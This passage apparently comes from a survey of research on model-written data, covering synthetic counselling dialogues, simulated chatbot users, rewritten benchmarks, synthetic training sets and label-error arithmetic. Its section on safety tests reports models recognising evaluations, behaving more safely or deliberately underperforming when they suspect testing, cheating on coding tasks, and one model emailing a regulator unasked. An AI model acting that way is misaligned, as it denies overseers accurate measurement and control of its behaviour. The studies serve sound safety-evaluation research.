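To measure responsiveness, Gong and colleagues looked at three turns at a time: a client's message, the counsellor's reply and the client's next message. They asked how much the reply helps to predict the client's next state once the current state is known. The measure is called conditional mutual information:

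information = H(next state | current state) − H(next state | current state and counsellor's reply)

H is entropy, the same measure of spread that Inoshita and colleagues applied to emotion labels.

Suppose a counsellor uses two strategies, reassurance and asking a question, equally often with highly distressed clients. If 50% of clients calm down after reassurance and 20% after a question, 35% calm down overall, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.934 bits. Given the strategy, the entropy is 1 bit for reassurance and 0.722 bits for a question, an average of 0.861 bits. The strategy therefore provides 0.934 − 0.861 ≈ 0.07 bits of information about whether a client calms down. It would provide none if 35% calmed down after either strategy.

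The calculation is "conditional" because it treats clients at each level of distress separately and then averages the results. Otherwise, a counsellor who reassured only clients who were already fairly calm would seem very effective.

In a limited sample, even meaningless labels appear to carry a little information. To correct for this, Gong and colleagues shuffled the counsellor's turns among clients in the same state and subtracted the information that remained. They shuffled only within the same fifth of the conversation, because otherwise a counsellor who always asks questions early and makes suggestions late would seem to calm a client who was going to improve late anyway.

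The table gives the corrected results for the counsellor's strategy and for the emotion the counsellor expresses.

| Dataset | Who wrote it | Ends positive | Strategy (bits) | Emotion (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESConv | Two people | 67% | 0.039 | 0.019 |
| AnnoMI | People performing demonstrations | 28% | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| PsyDial | Human counsellor, model client | 57% | 0.027 | 0.020 |
| CACTUS | One model | 78% | 0.040 | 0.009 |
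| PsychEval | One model | 48% | 0.034 | 0.008 |
| SimPsyDial | Two models | 84% | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| PsyChain | A chain of models | 88% | 0.004 | 0.007 |
| Zero-shot | One model | 61% | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| Baseline, part 1 | One model | 48% | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| Dual Agent | Two models | 20% | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| Baseline, part 2 | Two models | 7% | 0.003 | 0.003 |

The figures are small even for the human conversations. In the example with two strategies, 0.019 bits would correspond to calming rates of about 43% and 27%, and 0.002 bits to 37.5% and 32.5%. So a supporter's tone is modestly related to what the client feels next in ESConv, and almost unrelated in the Dual Agent set.

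Every fully synthetic dataset had a significantly weaker emotional connection than ESConv. The results for strategy are less clear, because CACTUS and PsychEval matched the human figure. Gong and colleagues attribute the match to a single model writing both sides from a plan. If the plan has the client improve at a certain point, the model can put a suitable suggestion just before it. Something similar may explain PsyDial's high figures, since GPT-4o wrote the client's messages around existing replies.

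People produced all of AnnoMI, yet its strategy figure is lower than those of four fully synthetic datasets and two-thirds lower than ESConv's. Its sessions are staged demonstrations of motivational interviewing, a method for changing habits such as drug use, and many of the clients don't start out distressed. A low figure therefore doesn't prove that a model wrote the dialogue, because the figure also depends on the kind of conversation.

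### Asking for responsiveness in the prompt

Gong and colleagues tested the simplest remedy, which is to tell the model what is missing. For each weakness, they had GPT-4o write 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with an added instruction. One instruction was that clients shouldn't recover merely because the conversation was nearing its end. Another was that the client's next feeling should depend on the emotional quality of the counsellor's last message, so that a detached reply might make the client feel worse. They repeated the tests with three newer models.

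| Model | Recovery onset (human 0.56) | Strategy, bits (human 0.039) | Emotion, bits (human 0.019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 → 0.38 | 0.007 → 0.013 | 0.001 → 0.002 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.59 → 0.43 | 0.010 → 0.009 | 0.001 → 0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.42 → 0.44 | 0.009 → 0.012 | 0.005 → 0.002 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.52 → 0.49 | 0.011 → 0.008 | 0.009 → 0.008 |

With GPT-4o, the instructions moved the shape of recovery closer to the human pattern. Recovery began later, positive endings rose from 53% to 58%, and the mix of distress curves became more like ESConv's. The emotional connection hardly changed. The newer models did no better on responsiveness, and their recovery patterns improved only partly. With GPT-6.1 Sol, 81% of the improvement originally came in the last fifth of the conversation. The new prompt reduced this to 63% but also moved the onset of recovery away from the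 human value.

A model that writes a whole conversation at once can follow an instruction about its overall shape, because it can place the recovery wherever the instruction says. But to follow an instruction to react to each message, the model has to apply it dozens of times while also planning how the conversation ends. This explanation fits the results, but the tuning experiments covered only conversations that one model wrote in one go, so they don't show whether two separate models would have responded better to the same instructions.

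### How far the counselling result reaches

The emotion labels are the study's weakest point. GPT-5.6 Luna assigned them, and their reliability was checked only against two other models' labels on 705 messages (kappa 0.62 to 0.68). Agreement between models doesn't show that people would label the messages the same way. Inoshita and colleagues also found that models recognise emotions better when people express them explicitly. If synthetic clients name their feelings while real ones only hint at them, the labels will be more accurate for the synthetic conversations. Random errors normally weaken a statistical association, so this problem alone would make the figures for human conversations too low and the measured gap smaller than the real one.

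Other errors could exaggerate the gap. Gratitude was the second most common label for real clients, and the measure may count simple politeness, such as thanking a supporter for wishing them luck, as emotional responsiveness.

ESConv, the one fully real dataset, also consists of peer support rather than therapy, given in short conversations by crowd workers with some training. Gong and colleagues found that distress fell by 0.041 per supporter turn in ESConv but by only 0.009 in GPT-4o's conversations. Part of this difference comes from conversation length. ESConv conversations average about 30 messages, while the prompt for GPT-4o asked for 60 to 80, so the same total relief would be spread over more than twice as many turns.

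A model translated the Chinese datasets into English before labelling, which may have weakened some of the emotion. The finding that synthetic counselling reproduces endings better than responsiveness is well supported for the datasets tested. How synthetic counselling compares with professional therapy is unknown, because nobody has yet applied these measures to a large set of real therapy sessions.

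### Real therapy sessions on video

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feel the Difference?*, transcribed 76 recorded CBT sessions from public video sites and compared 58 of them with CACTUS dialogues about the same kinds of problem. They repeated the comparison with ten different samples. They used a word list, rather than a model, to score how pleasant, how agitated and how in control each word sounds, and averaged the scores over a moving window of ten words.

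Real sessions varied much more in agitation than synthetic ones, and real counsellors varied more in both agitation and pleasantness. Real clients varied more in agitation in six of the ten comparisons, while synthetic clients tended to vary more in pleasantness. The emotional curves of real and synthetic sessions had little in common, but neither did those of two real sessions, so the difference is weak evidence of whether CACTUS is realistic. A word list also ignores context, so "happy" gets the same score in "I'm happy" and "I'm not happy".

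A later comparison supports the same conclusion. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) reports that synthetic conversations matched real sessions in average agitation and sense of control, but not in how much the emotions varied. The synthetic conversations also had a more varied vocabulary, so a check for repeated words would have made them look better than the real ones.

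### Replacing one character in a script

Quality can also change over the course of a dialogue. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues*, Lu, Jeuring and Gatt (2025) used a negotiation training exercise in which a learner talks to a scripted character. They trained a version of Llama 3 on 90 similar exercises and had it write an alternative to each of the character's 23 replies. Thirty-eight people then compared and rated the two versions without knowing which was which.

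Averaged over the whole exercise, ratings of the human and model replies did not differ significantly. But ratings of the human replies rose as the dialogue went on, while those of the model's replies fell. The gap changed by about 0.03 points per turn on a five-point scale, or more than 0.6 points by the end. Most raters preferred the human reply at 20 of the 23 turns, although the model's share of the votes ranged from 5% to 68% across turns, with no clear trend.

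The design of the comparison favoured the human replies, because professional designers had written them in advance as part of the ideal path through the exercise, and the learner's lines were written to follow them. A reasonable reply from the model could seem out of place simply because the learner's next line answered a different reply. The study shows that a model struggled to take over one role in a finished script, but it is weaker evidence about how a model would do in an open conversation.

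### Meetings without misunderstandings

In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 continue 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates for 30 turns each, playing every participant. They then counted ten kinds of behaviour that make human conversation untidy, including misunderstandings, interruptions, evasive answers and repetition.

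When the prompt asked only for human-like conversation, these behaviours almost disappeared, especially if the model wrote all 30 turns at once. Kamoi and colleagues then listed the behaviours and told the models to include them as often as the preceding human conversation did. With one turn per request, GPT-4.1 produced far too many of them. In one meeting that GPT-5.1 wrote, a student misunderstood a professor's point, and a second student misunderstood it again right after the professor corrected the first. With 30 turns per request, the instruction had almost no effect on GPT-4.1. Training GPT-4.1 on real meetings helped with most behaviours but led to strings of turns in which people only agreed with each other, saying "Exactly", "That's right" or "Okay".

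Counts of individual behaviours revealed the excess repetition, but ratings of whole conversations did not. A model judge scored the human conversations 5.2 out of 10 for consistency and 5.7 for collaboration, and the specially trained model's conversations 5.3 and 5.7. Readers may likewise recognise a simulated scene as the intended quarrel or negotiation even if the speakers never mishear each other.

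OpenAI's o4-mini produced the individual counts, so their accuracy depends on that model. In a sample of 1,080 turns, five human annotators marked 33 interruptions on average, while o4-mini marked 12. It also marked 42 unclear statements, compared with the annotators' 10. The annotators hardly agreed with one another on which conversations contained misunderstandings. The exact frequencies are therefore uncertain, but the broad contrast between untidy human meetings and tidy simulated ones is too large for these errors to explain.

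People also pause mid-sentence and make false starts, which makes the end of a turn hard to predict. *TurnTurk-GPT* (2026), a study of software that predicts when a Turkish speaker has finished, describes synthetic turns as short, complete sentences. They contained no such pauses or false starts, and a model trained only on synthetic turns did worst.

### Simulated chatbot users

The largest body of recent work is about simulated users, models that play the human in a conversation with a chatbot so that developers can test the chatbot cheaply. In an early study, *Real or Robotic?*, Ivey, Kumar and colleagues (2024) gave nine models the opening of real conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and asked them to write the user's next message. All nine models' predictions had little in common with the real messages, though the results varied with which of 50 prompts was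 used. The models also almost never ended the conversation.

The models in that study are obsolete, but its human comparison is still instructive. Twelve people did the same task and matched the original user's vocabulary, meaning and style no better than the models did. They were better only at matching sentence structure and predicting when the user would stop. One person can't reliably guess another's next message, so a poor match with a particular message doesn't show that a model lacks anything human. Later studies mostly compare patterns across many conversations instead.

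In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared seven simulated users with 1,000 real conversations on the same tasks. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2, given a detailed persona, wrote 2,100. The prompt-based simulated users also volunteered more personal details and praised the chatbot more. Liu and colleagues conclude that tests with such users may make chatbots look better than they are.

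For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shopping tasks that benchmark developers normally run with a simulated customer. The same customer-service agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. As a simulated customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its turns, compared with 15% for people, and 1% of its turns were short, compared with 29% for people. On an index of similarity to human customers, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. The people were also playing a role, so customers whose flights had really been cancelled might be even less patient.

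Prompting hasn't closed the gap between synthetic and human dialogues either. When Zhou and colleagues wrote their findings into the prompt for GPT-5-mini, some features became more human, but the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar failure for simulated search users, who wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users. Retraining the model closed the gap, but instructions to be brief changed only the averages. After those instructions, a classifier given one real and one simulated session could still identify the real one at least 85% of the time.

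Studies disagree about simulators trained on real users' messages. Liu and colleagues found that one of them, UserLM, was generally the closest to real users, though its training data overlapped with their test conversations. Zhou and colleagues ranked it below most ordinary models. Differences between the tasks probably explain the disagreement. UserLM writes like a person but often omits requests it is supposed to make, which matters more when a customer needs to change a booking than in casual chat.

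In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) first trained a small model on real users' messages, then rewarded it for mentioning everything in its assigned task and for fooling a detector of simulated users. They retrained the detector every 25 steps. With a fixed detector, the simulator learned within 75 steps to fool it by writing longer messages in fewer turns. Rewarding naturalness as rated by a model judge made the simulator easier to detect than not rewarding naturalness at all.

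The user simulator UserLM-2.0 produced a valid conversation 46% of the time, compared with 14% for the best earlier simulator and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Real conversations were valid 80% of the time. A conversation counted as valid if it covered the task, ended properly and passed as natural. UserLM-2.0 also revealed its requirements at a pace closer to that of real users, who had stated 56% of what they wanted by the end of their first message. Two ordinary models that Gul and colleagues examined had stated 70% to 77% by that point.

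The test of naturalness was lenient because a conversation passed if any one of three detectors classified it as real. A detector trained specifically on UserLM-2.0 gave that model's conversations an average 9% probability of being real, compared with 96% for human conversations. On tasks with seven requirements, just 13% of UserLM-2.0's conversations were valid.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) concludes that simulators given detailed user profiles can be an effective, low-cost substitute for people when evaluating chatbots. This is compatible with the inflated success rates that Zhou and colleagues found. If easy simulated customers raise every agent's score by about the same amount, the ranking of agents may still be correct. But it could be wrong if one agent handles vague or impatient people much better than another, because a simulator that is never vague or impatient would not reveal the difference.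 Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check the ranking.

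## Training sets and test questions written by models

Developers use model-written text both to train other models and to test them, and errors that do little harm in training can make a test misleading. Suppose a tenth of the labels in a set of film reviews are wrong at random. A classifier trained on the reviews still mostly learns the right rule, because correct labels outnumber wrong ones nine to one and the mistakes follow no pattern. But if a tenth of the answers in a test's key are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 90%, and a model that makes the same mistakes as the key can score higher.

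A test can be useless even if every answer in its key is correct. If every model scores 99%, the scores don't show which model is better. If all the test's requests are tidy and polite, the scores are a poor guide to how a model handles messy or rude ones. Gaps like these harm training data too, but a developer can measure that harm by testing the trained model on human-written examples, whereas a developer who has only a synthetic test has nothing to check it against.

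### Rewriting two reading tests

*What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (Gill, Ravichander and Marasović, 2025) compares two respected reading tests with versions rewritten by a model. CondaQA tests reasoning about negation, and DROP tests reasoning about quantities. People wrote the original questions about Wikipedia passages.

In one CondaQA passage, a fire destroys nearly everything a man owns except a guitar and a car, and the question is whether he could use his guitar afterwards. Annotators edited the passage so that the guitar burns too, which changes the answer. They also wrote a version that rewords the negation and one that removes it. A model counts as consistent only if it answers correctly for the original and all three edits, which is hard to do by relying on an incidental word. DROP has similar edits, including some that add a reasoning step to the question.

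Gill and colleagues generated the data with the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The model did badly with the instructions written for crowd workers, so they wrote new prompts that split the task into steps. For CondaQA, the model had to identify what the passage negated, work out what followed from that, and then write a question. It wrote eight questions per passage. The researchers used further prompts to have a model check whether each question was about the negation, asked for an implication instead of a stated fact, had a permitted type of answer, and avoided repeating the negation. The first question to pass every check went into the dataset.

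To pass the DROP checks, a question had to draw on more than one part of the passage, ask only one thing, have a permitted type of answer and need no outside knowledge, such as the rules of a sport. Giving the model examples of nine kinds of numerical reasoning also helped, but a similar list for CondaQA sharply reduced the share of valid questions, so a prompt that works for one test may not work for another.

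One of the researchers then judged whether the questions followed the original guidelines. For CondaQA, 72.8% of 114 questions did, and for DROP, 88.7% of a sample of about 100 did. In an earlier check, all 16 questions produced with the final DROP prompt had been valid. If 88.7% of all its questions are valid, the chance of that result is 0.887¹⁶, or about 15%, so a perfect score on such a small sample is weak evidence that the prompt is reliable. Edits were less reliable than questions. Most edits that reworded or removed a negation were valid, but many that added a reasoning step were not.

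### Preferred by researchers and easier for models

Gill and colleagues next showed 16 language-technology researchers pairs of human and generated items, without telling them which was which, and asked them to choose the one that better met the guidelines. The researchers preferred the generated CondaQA question in 35.5% of pairs and the human one in 32.3%, with ties in the rest. On DROP questions the figures were 25.0% and 18.8%. They clearly preferred the human items in only one category, the DROP edits that add a reasoning step. They also judged 64.5% of the generated CondaQA questions valid, compared with 58.1% of the human ones. Gill and colleagues think the generated items did well because they were simpler and followed the definitions more closely, whereas the original annotators had interpreted the rules in their own ways and sometimes added flair.

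To compare difficulty, the researchers kept only generated items that one of them judged valid and for which at least two of three people agreed on the answer. They then tested five models on both the human-written and generated versions. The table gives the scores in per cent, with the human-written version first. The DROP score includes partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

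| Model | CondaQA, original passage | CondaQA, all four passages right | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 → 79.7 | 39.5 → 45.5 | 59.3 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 → 84.1 | 37.2 → 47.7 | 61.7 → 84.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 → 83.1 | 41.9 → 52.3 | 74.3 → 90.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 → 81.4 | 51.2 → 36.4 | 50.5 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 70.7 → 76.3 | 39.5 → 38.6 | 57.9 → 75.8 |

The generated questions were generally easier, and not only for the model that wrote them. The main exception is Llama, which was less consistent on the generated CondaQA passages than on the human ones. The ranking of the models also changed on CondaQA. On the original passages, GPT-4o came last with human questions and first with generated ones, while Llama went from first to last on consistency in the generated version. Someone choosing a model for its handling of negation would have picked a different one with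 each version. On DROP, the order of the five models stayed the same.

These results come from small samples, with only 44 complete sets of generated CondaQA passages. Llama's 36.4% is 16 of the 44, and a few different answers would have moved it up the ranking, so its fall could be due to chance.

The other weakness is that the human DROP questions in the comparison were unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 questions from the original test set, close to its 84.8 on the generated questions. For o3-mini, the gap of almost 17 points shrinks to about 7 if the comparison uses its score of 84.3 on a larger set of human questions. Gill and colleagues ruled out an error in their scoring but couldn't fully explain the difference. The CondaQA result is more convincing on this point, since o3-mini scored 72.4% on both the sample and the larger human set.

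The human CondaQA questions averaged 27 words and the generated ones 18, which may partly explain why the generated ones were easier. Gill and colleagues also suspect their prompts, which split the task into steps. This made the questions valid but may also have made them simple. Requiring two of three people to agree on an answer may have removed some hard questions along with the ambiguous ones. Researchers could prompt for harder questions, but they would then have to check every new batch for validity, collect human answers and test models on it, which would use up much of the saving. Selecting questions because current models fail on them tends to produce artificial ones.

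### Newer generators

GPT-4 Turbo is long out of date, and newer models write much better questions. For *CHIMERA* (2026), a synthetic training set for reasoning, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro each wrote 200 mathematics and physics problems. Two other models ranked them against 200 problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a test written by human experts. On average, both judges rated the generated problems higher for clarity, sound formulation and depth of reasoning.

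This doesn't show whether the new problems are as hard as the human-written ones. The researchers in Gill and colleagues' study also liked the generated questions, which turned out to be easier. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that model judges tend to favour style, which adds further doubt. A better measure of difficulty is how often models and people solve the problems.

A model's ratings of how hard its own questions are can be unreliable. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o was told to write hard programming problems. It wrote 385, then rated 384 of them as medium. It also rated most of the hard problems from a programming site as easy.

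Better generators may not make test items more representative. *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026) describes faulty programs that a model wrote to imitate beginners. Annotators took 164 of the 196 programs for human work and rated their mistakes more plausible than those of real students (4.27 against 3.78 on average). But 68% of the synthetic mistakes were wrong conditions or wrong boundaries, while real students' mistakes were more tangled. The synthetic programs would be good for checking whether a tutoring system recognises textbook misconceptions, but a system that passed might still fail with real beginners. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found a similar gap in model graders, which had much more trouble with real students' mathematical reasoning than with synthetic solutions.

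### Synthetic examples for training

Early work suggested that the performance a developer loses by training on synthetic examples depends on how subjective the task is. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, had GPT-3.5 write 3,000 texts per label for ten tasks, then trained small classifiers on either these texts or an equal amount of human data. 54 crowd workers compared the tasks in pairs to rank them by subjectivity. The table shows five of the tasks, with the two least subjective at the top. Scores are F1, in per cent, on human-written test data.

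| Task | Human data | Synthetic data | Synthetic data, with human examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 95.3 | 89.3 | 91.5 |
| Spam | 97.2 | 93.8 | 94.3 |
| Irony in tweets | 72.2 | 63.4 | 81.5 |
| Sarcasm in news | 89.9 | 51.1 | 63.6 |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 | 86.9 |

Classifiers trained on synthetic data lost about 3 to 6 points on the objective tasks and around 40 on sarcasm and humour. Even within one task, they did better on texts that people agreed about.

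Subjectivity may not be the whole explanation, though. The classifier trained on human data scored 97% on humour, so the labels in that dataset can't have been very ambiguous. GPT-3.5's jokes may have been unlike the ones people wrote. Showing GPT-3.5 some real examples recovered about three-quarters of the loss, which fits this explanation. On irony, the classifier trained on synthetic data written with examples even outscored the one trained on human data.

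A year later, in *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way*, Ashok and May (2024) tested mixtures of human and synthetic training data on eight datasets for checking claims or answering questions against a source text. GPT-3.5 wrote new claims and questions from the same kind of texts, and Ashok and May replaced a growing share of the human examples with these while keeping the total constant. Replacing up to 90% usually lowered performance only slightly, but replacing the last 10% often lowered it more than all the earlier replacements combined. Including just 125 human examples in a set of 5,000 noticeably improved performance over purely synthetic data.

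They also estimated how many synthetic examples it takes to match 200 human ones. They fitted a curve to the accuracy y of models trained on x synthetic examples, then solved it for the size that would give the accuracy y\* reached with the human examples added:

y = a₀ + a₁ log x, so x\* = exp((y\* − a₀) / a₁)

Matching the benefit of 200 extra human examples took a median of 237 extra synthetic examples for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, about 6,000 and 17,000 for two others, and almost 37,000 for a dataset of questions about fairy tales. One human example was therefore equivalent to between about 1 and 185 synthetic ones, depending on the dataset.

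The larger figures are sensitive to small errors in measuring accuracy because accuracy rises with the logarithm of the amount of synthetic data. Suppose that each doubling of the synthetic data adds one point of accuracy, and a developer already has 8,000 synthetic examples. If 200 human examples add two points, matching that gain takes two doublings, or 24,000 more synthetic examples. Matching a three-point gain takes 56,000 more, so a one-point error in measuring accuracy can more than double the estimate. Ashok and May advise against taking the numbers literally.

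Simple quality checks would not have revealed the difference between the human and synthetic data. In FEVER, 20% of the human claims were duplicates, compared with 5.5% of the synthetic ones. The synthetic questions were longer than the human ones, the opposite of what Gill and colleagues found, so length does not indicate quality. The synthetic examples also copied more wording from the source text, which may matter because someone checking a claim in practice will often have to match it to a source that uses different words.

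In *SocialDial*, a study of Chinese social norms, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2023) found that classifiers trained only on ChatGPT's dialogues did poorly on human-written ones, but that adding the synthetic dialogues to human data improved the classifiers.

### Which examples a classifier learns from

More recent research looks at individual examples instead of whole datasets. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, from September 2026, follows each example while a classifier trains on it. At every step t, the classifier gives the example's correct label some probability pₜ. The average of these probabilities over T steps is the classifier's confidence, and their standard deviation is the variability:

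confidence = (1/T) Σ pₜ

variability = √((1/T) Σ (pₜ − confidence)²)

Here are three invented examples over four steps:

| Probability of the correct label | Confidence | Variability | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 | Easy |
| 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | Hard |
| 0.20, 0.70, 0.40, 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.27 | Ambiguous |

Hard examples are often mislabelled or very unusual. Ambiguous ones tend to lie near the border between two labels, where a classifier can learn the most.

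The study used freely downloadable models with 4 to 27 billion parameters to generate data for four tasks. Most of the synthetic datasets for sentiment and emotion were easier to learn than the human ones. The largest generator, Gemma 3 27B, produced no hard examples for emotion. Changing the prompt had no consistent effect, even though one prompt asked for ambiguous examples.

The classifiers trained on synthetic data were much less accurate. On a task with five grades of sentiment, they scored between 38.3% and 43.0%, compared with 58.1% for a classifier trained on human data. The human training data came from the same source as the test set, which gave it an advantage. But on Yelp reviews, which came from a different source, training on human data still gave 57.1% accuracy, compared with at most 44.1% for synthetic data.

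Easy examples were also more useful for training in the human data than in the synthetic data. A classifier trained on only the highest-confidence third of the human examples reached 56.5% accuracy, almost as high as with all of them. With the equivalent third of the data from Gemma 3 12B, accuracy fell to 19.9%, no better than guessing among five grades. Easy synthetic examples may contain little beyond an obvious cue, whereas easy human examples still contain information about how people express an opinion.

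Synthetic examples were also more likely to be easy for one type of classifier and hard for another. A synthetic training set that works well with one classifier may therefore work poorly with another.

None of the generators in this study was close to the best models of 2026, and stronger ones might do better. The main change since 2023 is in the explanation of the problem. The early studies measured how much synthetic data reduced accuracy, while this one shows that small generators leave out much of the difficult material and don't reliably produce it when asked. Ashok and May's advice to include some human examples is still reasonable, because those examples are a direct source of that material.

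### Safety tests that look like tests

Unlike a mathematics problem, a safety test may be invalid if the model recognises it as a test, because developers want to know what the model does when nobody is testing it. Models now write many of these safety tests too. In Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, one model plays the user and invents the surroundings, including the output of any commands the tested model runs. Another model judges the transcript. If the tested model detects that the scenario is artificial and behaves better because of it, the audit will underestimate the risk.

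Models can often detect that a prompt is a test. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) compared the internal activations of Llama 3.3 70B when the context pointed to a test and when it pointed to real use. They took the average difference as a direction and scored prompts along it from four collections of scenarios about deception. By this measure, 37% of the prompts in one collection looked like tests, as did 81%, 94% and 100% in the others.

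In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's own work to the model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each conventional test as evaluations, but only 5.4% of those from real ChatGPT conversations. One of the tests was AIME, a mathematics competition written by people, so even tests that aren't synthetic can be recognisable. The signs were often in the format, such as an exam-style question or a request to save the answer under a particular file name.

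In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were in an evaluation. They did so more often when the text was written in the style of an AI researcher.

A model may recognise a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found an internal distinction between test prompts and real ones in all six open models it examined. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to test prompts contained no sign of awareness, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did. The test prompts came from benchmarks and the real ones from chat logs, which also differ in subject and format, so the signal may partly reflect those differences. Developers still take the problem seriously, and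 Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

*When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) tests how models' behaviour changes when they are told that they are being evaluated. The models distorted information less and used risky methods less, both of which looked like safer behaviour. They also became slightly more likely to underperform on purpose, since showing less ability appeared safer. Evaluations could therefore underestimate models' dangerous capabilities and overestimate their honesty.

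### Making the scenarios more realistic

If recognition distorts the results, more realistic tests should give different ones. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and code. They measured realism by how often an audit transcript seemed more real than a transcript of actual use, so 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. The rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the tested models cheated on their coding tasks about as often as before.

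Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They had the auditor draft four versions of each move. A second copy of the tested model criticised whatever looked artificial, the auditor revised each draft twice, and the copy then picked the most lifelike one.

| Tested model | Realism before | Realism after | Measured misbehaviour |
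|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |

The revisions also changed what the audits tested, so the increases may not mean that models had behaved better because they suspected a test. The harm was often explicit in the original scenarios, while the revised ones hid it in routine work. Sonnet 4.6 had refused the explicit requests but went along with some of the hidden ones, often after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5 had mostly misbehaved by taking drastic steps that nobody asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when it had proof of wrongdoing and no person to turn to. The more realistic revised scenarios rarely put it in that position. An artificial test can therefore give the wrong answer even if the model never suspects anything, because its situations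 differ from those in actual use.

When Ahlqvist and colleagues started audits with the first message of real coding sessions so that the tasks matched, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 still picked the real transcript more than 80% of the time.

Another approach is to have models invent less of the test material. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) starts its audits from recordings of real coding sessions. Williams and colleagues go further and take real ChatGPT conversations up to a user's message, then have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the resulting conversations as evaluations, nearly the same share as for real conversations.

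Williams and colleagues also checked their predictions after release. In 13 cases where the rate of a type of prohibited content changed at least 1.5-fold, the replayed conversations predicted the direction of the change 12 times, and OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts did so 7 times. Those prompts had also come from real users, so the advantage came from using a representative sample, not from who wrote the text. The method has also made large errors. It underestimated one form of cheating 21-fold, and across all categories its predictions for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming no change from the previous model.

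Replaying conversations can't fully replace invented scenarios. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the method can't be expected to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. The most serious risks may be rarer than that or arise only in jobs that nobody has yet given to a model. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that a model given such a job may reasonably suspect a test, however well the details imitate real use.

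## How label errors change research conclusions

A mostly correct set of labels can still lead to a wrong research conclusion if the errors are concentrated in one of the groups being compared.

### How a model can reverse a comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two online forums is more hostile. In truth, 30% of posts in forum A are hostile and 20% in forum B. She uses a model that catches 80% of hostile posts (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of harmless ones (its specificity). The share of posts that the model marks as hostile is

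marked share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

The share labeled positive is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 31% for forum A and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 24% for forum B, so the true gap of 10 points shrinks to 7. When the error rates are the same in both groups, the measured gap is the true gap multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 here. The researcher still gets the direction right, though she could miss a small gap.

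Now suppose that people in forum B tease each other harshly, and that the model correctly labels only 80% of the harmless posts there. It then marks 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of forum B's posts as hostile, and forum B looks like the more hostile forum.

| | Forum A | Forum B, same error rates | Forum B, more false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly hostile | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| Marked as hostile | 31% | 24% | 32% |
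| Accuracy | 87% | 88% | 80% |

If the forums have the same number of posts, overall accuracy falls only from 87.5% to 83.5%, so a researcher who checked nothing else would have little reason to worry. Labelling more posts would only make her more certain of the wrong answer.

She could undo the errors if she knew the error rates, because the formula also works backwards:

true share = (marked share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

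For forum A, (0.31 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 30%. But she needs each forum's own rates. If she applied forum A's specificity to forum B, she would get (0.32 − 0.1) / 0.7 ≈ 31%, and the forums would still be in the wrong order.

### More accurate labels, worse estimates

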